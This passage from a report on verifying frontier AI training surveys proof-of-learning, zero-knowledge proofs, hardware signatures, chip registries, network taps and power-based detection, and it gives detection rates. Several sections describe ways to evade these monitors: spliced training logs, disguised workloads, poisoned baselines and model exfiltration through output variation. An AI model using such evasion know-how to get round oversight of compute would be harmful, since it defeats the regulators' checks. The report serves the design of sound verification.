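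Expertise may also be limited to familiar situations. Research on auctions has found that construction executives avoid overbidding in their own trade by using rules of thumb learned for particular situations, but cannot apply those rules in laboratory auctions. An AI regulator sees few frontier training runs, and the methods change between runs, so it has little opportunity to develop such rules.

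A regulator may recognise that a firm's silence is suspicious and still be reluctant to act on it. The website Transparency Policy reports some evidence that restaurant inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI regulator could face stronger pressure to be lenient, since refusing permission might delay a product worth billions.

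Even a skilled and firm regulator would still face the problem of selection. The predicted correlation for three balls out of 50 is only 0.22, even for a receiver who makes no mistakes. Receivers also knew how many balls the sender had drawn, while a regulator may not know how many tests a developer ran. The regulator could require developers to register their tests before running them and then report every result. Only reducing the number of tests would be a cruder remedy, because receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment learned about as much from the best three balls out of ten as from three out of three.

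## Tests of methods for proving that a declared training run took place

Economic theory explains what a regulator can do with evidence that nobody can forge. A training log alone is not such evidence, because it is a computer file that anyone can write. Engineers have developed several ways to make false logs hard to produce or easy to detect. Most of their tests involve models with at most a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more.

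### Re-running part of the record

The most direct check is to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that a regulator could not do this routinely because it would need as much computing as all the original runs combined. Proof-of-learning requires less computing. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to help companies show that they had trained a model they claimed to own.

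In proof-of-learning, a checker uses the recorded data and settings to repeat the training between two saved snapshots of the weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a formal definition. Let θᵢ be a snapshot, xᵢ the data used next, g the training procedure and d a measure of distance. The log is valid if, for every i,

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε allows for small differences that arise when chips repeat the same training. A successful check proves that the recorded data and settings lead from one snapshot to within ε of the next, but not that the developer used them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several sets of weights may fall within the tolerance, and the 2023 paper discusses how different data can produce almost the same update.

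Proof-of-learning also aims only to stop forgers who spend less on computing than the original run cost. That is enough to protect ownership, but a regulator may face a company willing to spend more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a harder goal, proof-of-training-data, which should withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

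1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the item changes at all. The hashes together produce a seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model, then gives the checker the data, code, settings and snapshots.
3. The checker recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and data order match it.
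4. The checker tests a sample of the data for memorisation. A model fits data it has just seen unusually well, so this effect should peak in the snapshot taken right after the model trained on that data.
5. The checker re-runs a few segments, including any that look suspicious.

The seed stops a developer from inventing an innocent dataset to explain a finished model, because changing one item in the dataset would change the starting weights and the entire order of the training data.

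Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 18 segments. They also examined published snapshots of models with up to a billion parameters. With a 1% sample of the data, the tests used 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any re-runs. They detected spliced runs, invented snapshots and segments trained without some of the declared data.

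Hidden extra data was harder to find. Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more data of the same kind or 5% of a different kind to a single segment. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because a checker can test only for data it knows about. However, the weights changed by an unusual amount during that segment, and re-running it revealed the mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

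The checker must also have hardware that can repeat the training, and the developer must trust the checker with the data, code and weights. The seed requires data that exists before training starts, so the method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new training data as it learns. This is a serious gap now that post-training contributes much to capability.

### Making the computation repeatable

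A developer could hide small changes within the tolerance, but the tolerance is necessary because chips round their results. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and thousands of processors may finish their additions in a different order each time. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that these differences make the weights diverge, so even two honest runs will end with different hashes.

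If software fixes the order of the additions, the results can be identical to the last bit and the tolerance can be zero. This once seemed likely to slow down computing a lot. When Thinking Machines Lab made a model's answers exactly repeatable in 2025, its basic version processed about 61.5% less text in the same time, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built repeatable training software with "minimal performance overhead". One of its methods gives each processor separate storage for its results and then adds them up in a fixed order. DeepSeek had its own reason to do this, since repeatable training makes faults easier to trace.

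The overhead depends on how the developer divides the work among chips. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. But when developers split individual layers across chips, the settings that make training repeatable can reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest writing special software to avoid this loss.

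When a training run can be repeated exactly, a judge can also settle disputes about it with little computation. In the procedure by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor repeats the whole run, and both sides store hashes of their weights in a Merkle tree, a structure whose top hash changes if any entry below it changes. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare branches until they find where they first disagreed. About 20 comparisons are enough to find one step in a million, and the judge then repeats only the disputed part. *Verde* (2025) describes how to narrow the dispute to a single operation within the step, which reduces the judge's work about a hundredfold. However, somebody still has to repeat the complete run, and the result is reliable only if at least one of the two sides is honest.

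### Commit first, then answer a random challenge

A regulator that re-runs only some segments of a training run must keep its choice secret until the developer can no longer change the record. To fix the record without revealing it, the developer publishes a hash of each snapshot and batch of data during training, called a cryptographic commitment. The regulator then picks segments at random, as in the theory of random requests, and the developer must produce records that match the hashes. The regulator treats a refusal as a failed check.

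Suppose that f of the n segments are false, and that the regulator re-runs k different segments and recognises any false one it re-runs. Its chance of catching the developer is

P = 1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. If only one segment is false, this is simply k/n. For large n, it is close to 1 − (1 − f/n)ᵏ. A run with 1,000 segments gives these chances:

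| Segments re-run | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 99.6% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks work very well against widespread falsification. If 1% of a run's segments are false, checking about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. The fraction of segments the regulator has to check therefore falls as runs get longer.

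A single false segment is much harder to catch, and a developer may need only one to splice an undeclared run into the record. If the chance of detection is 5%, a fine would have to be at least 20 times the developer's gain to deter this. Looking for unusually large changes in the weights, as Choi and colleagues do, can raise that chance by directing the checker to the splice.

Storage is another constraint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of a million steps would take 810,000 terabytes. A developer would have to keep only occasional snapshots and recreate the rest on request, which again requires that the computation be repeatable.

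The most practical test so far is in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026). Their program runs alongside the training, signs a record of every update and links each record to the previous one. It also replays a random 1% of the updates during the run. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The program works best with split models because it can do its copying while the chips are communicating. Checking 1% of updates gives about a 10% chance of catching a developer who falsifies 10 updates, a 63% chance for 100 and a 95% chance for 300. Liu and Sharma report that the program is almost certain to detect changes to the data on the scale that earlier research found could corrupt a model.

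The replay happens on the developer's own chips, so the regulator does not need a matching cluster but must trust a program running on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to deter tampering and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. They accepted this assumption for speed, and a slower version could replace it with a cryptographic proof.

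### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The developer commits to its private numbers, such as the weights, and rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier test the equations without going through them one by one. It checks a claim about the sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so 30 rounds can cover about a billion terms. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must give an answer consistent with the previous one. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

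The proof shows that the developer knows numbers that match the commitments and satisfy the equations. The verifier must trust the cryptography and make sure that the equations describe the right calculation, but it doesn't have to trust the developer or the chip manufacturer. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, while producing it takes much more computation.

Several systems prove individual training steps. Kaizen covers a complete step for a small image-recognition network. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning in which only a small add-on to the model changes, and Xia and colleagues report that a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of the same kind. A newer system, zkLLMPoT, instead proves how well the finished model performs. The times below come from different hardware and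 settings, so they are not directly comparable.

| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A complete training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step for a small add-on | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A fine-tuning step for a small add-on | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of finished weights | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
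| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of finished weights | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score.

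This proves that the committed weights achieve a certain score on those texts. It does not prove any of the training steps, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The proof would be just as valid if a developer had copied the weights, used undeclared data or used ten times the declared compute. A good score shows that somebody trained the model, but not who or how.

The proving times are also estimates, not measurements of complete proofs for real models. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, using artificial numbers, and added up the results for an evaluation of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rates, would take about half an hour for a model with 13 billion parameters. A developer needs to do this only once per model.

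Akgül and colleagues prove that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, through the declared procedure, using data from a committed dataset. They don't prove how the starting model itself was trained. They combine the proofs for all the training steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about five to nine hours. To make the proofs manageable, they use simplified arithmetic, which increases the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

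Proving a full pre-training run this way would be impractical. If each proof took a thousand times as long as the step, a 90-day run would require almost 250 years of proving on the same cluster. Random challenges would greatly reduce the work, since proving 300 steps out of a million would take about 30% as much computing as the run. But a full training step is harder to prove than a small add-on. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, proving the same 300 steps would take 150 times as much computing as the entire run.

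Proving a property of the finished model, as zkLLMPoT does, can avoid some of the work of proving the whole training process. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a proof based on how close the model is to an optimum.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose to sample within each step. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and the auditor would ask it to prove that randomly chosen numbers in those results are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, 4,605 random checks would miss the problem at most about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The equations used in the proofs would also reproduce the chips' rounding, which existing systems replace with simpler arithmetic.

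Hashes alone would not show that the cluster had done the work, because the developer could publish a consistent set for a run that never took place. The auditor would therefore also record hashes of the traffic between the machines, preferably with its own device on the network cables.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would raise the developer's costs by 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Nobody has built it yet. The researchers expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. A fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the system. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each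 token, which include many frontier models.

### Signatures from secure hardware

Chips can also sign a record of the work they do. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip hashes the program it loads, and can hash the program's inputs and outputs too, then signs the hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that a chip with a genuine key ran a particular program on particular data, as long as the chip works as designed and nobody has stolen the key.

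The protected part of the chip is called a trusted execution environment. Xia and colleagues call this approach fast but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. The regulator also has to know what the program does, which a signature on its hash does not show. Akgül and colleagues rely on zero-knowledge proofs for the calculations and use signed statements as an optional way to confirm which code and settings a developer used. They argue that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data went into training.

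Rival countries may be unwilling to trust the same chip manufacturers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies control the chip designs, and estimate that chips built for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates a few years.

Signed records can still be incomplete. A developer could hand over genuine records from some chips and withhold those from others. If each chip numbered its records, the regulator could see when one was missing, but only for chips it knew about.

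### Listed data and unlisted data

A developer can more easily prove that a model trained on certain data than that it trained on nothing else. To show that a document was used, the developer can reveal its entry in the committed record and replay the training step that used it. Showing that a document was absent requires accounting for every change to the weights from the start of training to the finished model.

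The starting weights matter because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns, a developer could begin its record with a model it had already trained on private data. Choi and colleagues address this by deriving the starting weights from the seed. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to know the initial weights and check that an unbroken chain of updates leads from them to the finished model. If the verifier also has the data, their record can show whether an item was included.

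Even a complete list of the training data does not show where the data came from. In distillation, for instance, the student model's training record can include all the text the teacher model generated but omit the compute used to train the teacher.

### Why a genuine record gives only a lower bound

None of these methods stops a developer from submitting a perfect record of one training run and not disclosing another. Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware signatures would all confirm the record, because everything in it is true.

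A limit that applies to each model separately is easier to enforce. If a complete record leads from random starting weights to the released model, it gives the exact amount of computing that went directly into that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to build such a limit into the proofs. The developer would declare a maximum in advance, and each proof would carry a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

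and would fail if F(t) exceeded the maximum. The developer could still start another run without a declared maximum. To enforce a limit on all of a developer's training, the regulator would also have to monitor the rest of its computing for undeclared work.

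## Tests of methods for ruling out undeclared training

To rule out a second, undeclared run, a developer has to account for everything else its chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and the regulator checks the entries. The developer then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

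Let K be the number of operations the chips could have performed, and V the number that the regulator has verified as something other than training. Training then used at most K − V operations, and a size threshold requires evidence of this kind of upper bound. In the cluster example, K is 2×10^26, so a developer that trained with 0.8×10^26 must show that at least 1.0×10^26 of the other 1.2×10^26 were not used for training to prove it stayed within the limit.

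The proof fails if the regulator overlooks some chips, because K is then too low, or if it accepts false entries, because V is then too high. True entries can also hide undeclared training, because a job recorded at a million chip-hours might have needed only 800,000 if run efficiently, leaving 200,000 for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating how efficiently a given job could run among the unsolved research problems.

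### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspecting every chip would be slow and expensive. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes to inspect a random sample, under a scheme with three parts:

- Governments keep a registry of specialised AI chips and follow each one from the factory to its current owner.
- At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and records a hash of it.
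- For every snapshot, the developer must supply a training transcript that explains how those weights came about.

An inspector checks a chip's serial number, compares its hashes with the developer's transcripts and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. If even one inspected chip holds a snapshot from a forbidden run, the regulator has proof of the violation.

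The number of inspections depends on how many of the developer's chips the run used. Suppose that the developer owns C chips, each able to perform a operations a day, and that a run of H operations lasts T days. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with a probability of at least H/(aTC). If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in a monitoring period of Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

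q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)).

The chance that n inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must check s chips in each monitoring period, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × Tₘ/T.

The last factor spreads the inspections over the length of the run. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the legal threshold, H, do not prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees catching only runs of at least 2H. A regulator that wants to catch runs of 10^26 operations would therefore set H at 5 × 10^25.

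Shavit's calculations assume Nvidia H100 chips, one snapshot every ten days, monitoring periods of 30 days and a 90% chance of detection. With these values and a year-long run, the formula gives about 150 inspections a year for a developer with 100,000 chips and about 15,000 for a worldwide stock of ten million. Smaller runs require more inspections. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, even with chips three times as fast as the H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

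The formula assumes that training makes perfect use of every chip. Real runs need more chips, which makes them easier to catch. But several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, in which case inspectors would have to sample all the companies' chips as a single stock.

Nobody has built the whole system. One obstacle is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and their built-in software has no simple way to distinguish that work from training. Shavit expects that some chips will have to be exempt until engineers solve this, and that the guarantee will cover only the rest. Chips that count their own operations would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as still needing research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for the chips to become widespread.

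### Combining several kinds of evidence

Because no method can yet be relied on alone, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Rivals may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
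| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with declared work | Analysis probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants | Other countries cannot easily check it |

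In principle, any layer could verify compliance by itself if it were complete. Until then, incomplete layers can reinforce one another. If three layers each had an independent 30% chance of exposing an undeclared run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, although nobody knows how effective they would be.

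Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. They could also limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving each group only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. The chips could still serve customers, and the regulator could exclude them when checking for undeclared training without seeing the developer's code.

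### Recording what passes through the network

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs a system for governments that do not trust each other's chips. Devices on the data centre's cables send the regulator hashes of all passing traffic. The regulator later picks hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data into an isolated group of at least three small clusters of computers inside the data centre. The developer trusts one cluster, the regulator another and a third party another. Each cluster re-runs the recorded work separately, and results leave the building only if they match.

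The two sides need to trust only simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass splitters that copy the light in a cable. Cankaya suggests testing chips that the developer says are idle by filling their memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A chip that answers correctly and quickly enough has no memory left to hold a model.

When a re-run does not match the record, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya argues that both sides must agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches. Without a procedure, a cheating developer could blame every mismatch on a fault, and the agreement would soon collapse if the regulator treated every fault as cheating.

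In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe one component in detail, a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. The device exists only as a design and a simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have run similar components at full speed, but acknowledge that the complete device still needs testing.

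A tap at the edge of a data centre makes it hard to take out a model produced by undeclared training, but it does not prevent the training. Even that protection is incomplete, because language models' outputs vary slightly in ways that a re-run cannot fully predict. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, this variation could carry about 40 megabits a second out of a data centre with 200,000 chips. At that rate, someone could move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. Making outputs exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

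A rule that counts operations, however, is broken once the training has taken place, whether or not the model leaves. Taps on the internal network could record the training itself, but those cables carry far more data, and engineers have not yet shown that they can tap them cheaply at scale.

### Recognising training from power and chip readings

Training and other work put different demands on a chip, so a regulator might be able to tell them apart without seeing any data. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since measured error rates at three levels: a chip's own counters, the current supplied to the chip, and the power use of a whole data centre.

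In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor and trained a program to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the program in response. On kinds of disguise absent from its training data, the program's average accuracy was 92%, but on the hardest it ranged from 43% to 87%. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar hardware, especially when they trained the program on consumer chips and tested it on data-centre chips. If the developer owns the chips, the method also needs readings that the developer cannot falsify, and such protection does not yet exist.

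A meter on the building's power supply avoids this problem because the regulator can own it. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging updates about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this rhythm even when the tempo drifts. An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

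The program still detected training under seven of the eight disguises tested. The eighth could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, reaching the same result with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing. However, all the power data came from a simulation. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and the method does not cover training that lacks a regular cycle.

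In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tests a program that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving a model and training. The program flagged nearly all the training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training, disguised or not.

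| Study | Data | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, nine models of processor | 98.9% of training, all workloads together | 3.1% of other work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of five-minute observations, without disguise | 1% of observations |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second observations; all 188 hidden episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |

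Kimpson's method depends on the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind, the monitor raises false alarms when the chip does that work. With no recording of the chip at rest, for example, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if the developer secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm sounds, although a monitor can pass that test and still miss training that runs alongside other work. Because the developer can influence the recordings, inspectors would need complete control of the chip while making them.

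False alarms that seem rare on one chip become a problem in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 11,000 an hour. A single alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a regulator would still have to look for patterns across many chips before investigating.

These methods also identify the kind of work chips did, but not the amount. They could help the developer in the cluster example show that the other 1.2×10^26 operations went to serving customers. They would be less useful for checking whether chips used for declared training had done more training than was declared.

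### How much computation a power reading leaves open

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's total energy use limits how much it could have computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much work a chip could have done beyond what was declared without making its total energy use implausible. They assume that the regulator has a perfect meter and has separately confirmed that the declared work took place.

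The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the numbers involved, their format, where the chip stores them and how fast it runs, and a power meter measures none of these. Suppose a declared operation uses between r₁ and r₂ units of energy, where r₂ is higher. An honest developer could have used r₂ per operation, so the regulator must accept a total that high. But if the declared work used only r₁ per operation, the difference could have powered undeclared work. The energy the chip uses for purposes other than computing also varies, which creates the same problem.

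Let h be the declared work as a share of the chip's full capacity, r₀ the lowest energy cost of an undeclared operation, and b the allowance for the chip's other energy use. The energy limit on undeclared work, also as a share of full capacity, is

h × (r₂ − r₁)/r₀ + b.

Undeclared work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit of (1 − h) × γ, where γ is the speed of undeclared work relative to declared work. The bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits.

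Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100. For declared work in a 16-bit number format, r₁ was 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and r₂ was 2.19. The cheapest undeclared operation, in an 8-bit format that can run twice as fast, cost 0.51. The chip's other energy use varied by 41.2 watts, which makes b about 0.26. Hence

β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

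The first limit rises with h and the second falls, so the bound is largest where they meet, at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. In the worst case, a power reading therefore cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's declared-format capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the 8-bit operations are faster.

This may overstate the problem, since it combines the least favourable value of every quantity, and a real workload might never reach them all at once. To find out how much of the gap is real, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on a second A100 that used the same total energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, while the other also did undeclared work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. In the pair that reached 0.41, the declared work used about 22% of capacity, and the formula gives a bound of 0.72 at that level. The true worst case therefore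 lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The regulator can tighten the bound by gathering more information or making stronger assumptions. The table applies each bound to the cluster example, taking 2×10^26 operations as the cluster's peak capacity. The last column gives the largest declared total for which the regulator could be sure that training stayed within 10^26 operations.

| What the regulator knows or assumes | β | Operations not excluded (×10^26) | Largest total it can clear (×10^26) |
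|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.32 | None |
| It also re-runs the declared work at a known chip speed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It also assumes that undeclared work costs as much energy as two AI workloads measured on an A100 | 0.071 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| It also assumes that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A developer that declares 0.8×10^26 operations can be cleared only if β is no more than 0.1. If β is 0.059, the developer's total is at most about 0.92×10^26, so the regulator can decide that the duties do not apply. If β is 0.41, about 0.82×10^26 further operations cannot be ruled out, and the total could be 1.62×10^26. The regulator could not distinguish this developer from one that had used 1.6×10^26, and would have to treat the two alike. The comparison is approximate because the measured case had 22% declared use and this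 cluster has 40%.

Frontier training is unlikely to use the 8-bit format. If the regulator assumes that undeclared work uses a 16-bit format, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66. This does not help with this cluster, because at 40% declared use the energy limit is about 0.75 and only 0.60 of the capacity is free. The power reading therefore rules out nothing that the chips' speed had not already ruled out.

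The favourable figure of 0.059 also depends on conditions that regulators cannot yet meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the regulator knows how fast the chip was running, and no one has a deployable way to observe this from outside. Without that information, the bound stays at about 1. The bound of 0.34 holds only if the regulator's chips use almost the same energy as the developer's. A larger difference, such as might exist between manufacturers, would raise it to about 0.54. Undeclared training could also use less energy than the two workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

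All of these figures come from single A100 chips, measured with the chip's own energy counter rather than an external meter. A meter on a building's supply would also record cooling and power losses, which would widen the bound. Because β is a share of the chips' peak speed, the amount of computation it leaves unverified also depends on the cluster's capacity. A cluster of 104,000 H800 chips performs 2×10^26 operations in 90 days if it runs at 25% of its peak, but at full peak it would perform 8×10^26. A bound of 0.059 would therefore allow up to 0.47×10^26 undeclared operations. The total could then be 1.27×10^26, and the regulator could no longer decide the case.

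### Chips outside the registry

In the cluster example, a developer that declares 0.8×10^26 operations would need only another 0.2×10^26 on unregistered chips to reach the threshold. About 10,400 H800s running at 25% of peak speed could do that in 90 days.

Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can count them at the source, whereas a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Several small sites can also train one model together, so inspectors may have to monitor centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Chips could eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would show how far the chip is from that server. This would require better protection for each chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted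 the key could fake the location.

A registry that starts now would miss many older chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, and that governments might be unable to locate them all. Any such registry can reliably detect only training runs that are too large for the missing chips to carry out together.

Records from cloud companies can fill some of the gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable today, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and a customer can split its work among several providers. Infrared images can reveal heat from an unregistered data centre, but not what its chips are doing.

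Finding hidden sites depends largely on reports from people who know about them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can visit any site in a member country at short notice and the country has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this provision.

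### Restrictions on research

Even if a regulator could measure every large training run, better methods would let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. Some proposals for an international halt therefore also restrict research into new methods. Scher examines whether governments could verify such restrictions and lists 28 possible mechanisms, without deciding which research an agreement should prohibit.

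Compute accounting is of little use here because experiments can be tiny. Scher cites Barnett (2025), which found that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, or around 10^21 operations in total. That number of operations is one hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small in the world.

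Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at perhaps tens of thousands, few enough for interviews and some monitoring of their work. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and people can copy software far more easily than they can recruit experts.

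Most of the mechanisms therefore concern people and organisations. Laboratories could register experiments in advance, keep records for inspectors and accept resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has done since 1978. AI systems could review code for prohibited research and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would still have to check that the laboratory had submitted all its code and that the reviewing system was reliable.

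These measures work best at laboratories that governments already know about. A few people with eight chips and no plans to publish could evade nearly all of the measures. Scher expects that a ban would still discourage most researchers and investors, and informally estimates that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

Regulators could also look for the results of secret research. If a developer's new model is much more capable than its declared methods and computing can explain, the developer may have left something out of its declaration. For this, the regulator needs tests that measure the model's abilities accurately, even when the developer would prefer a low score.

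## What evaluation results prove about a trained model

Regulators often care more about what a model can do than about how its developer trained it. To find out what it can do, testers give it tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program, and score its outputs. As hard evidence, the result proves only that the tested model gave those outputs in that setting.

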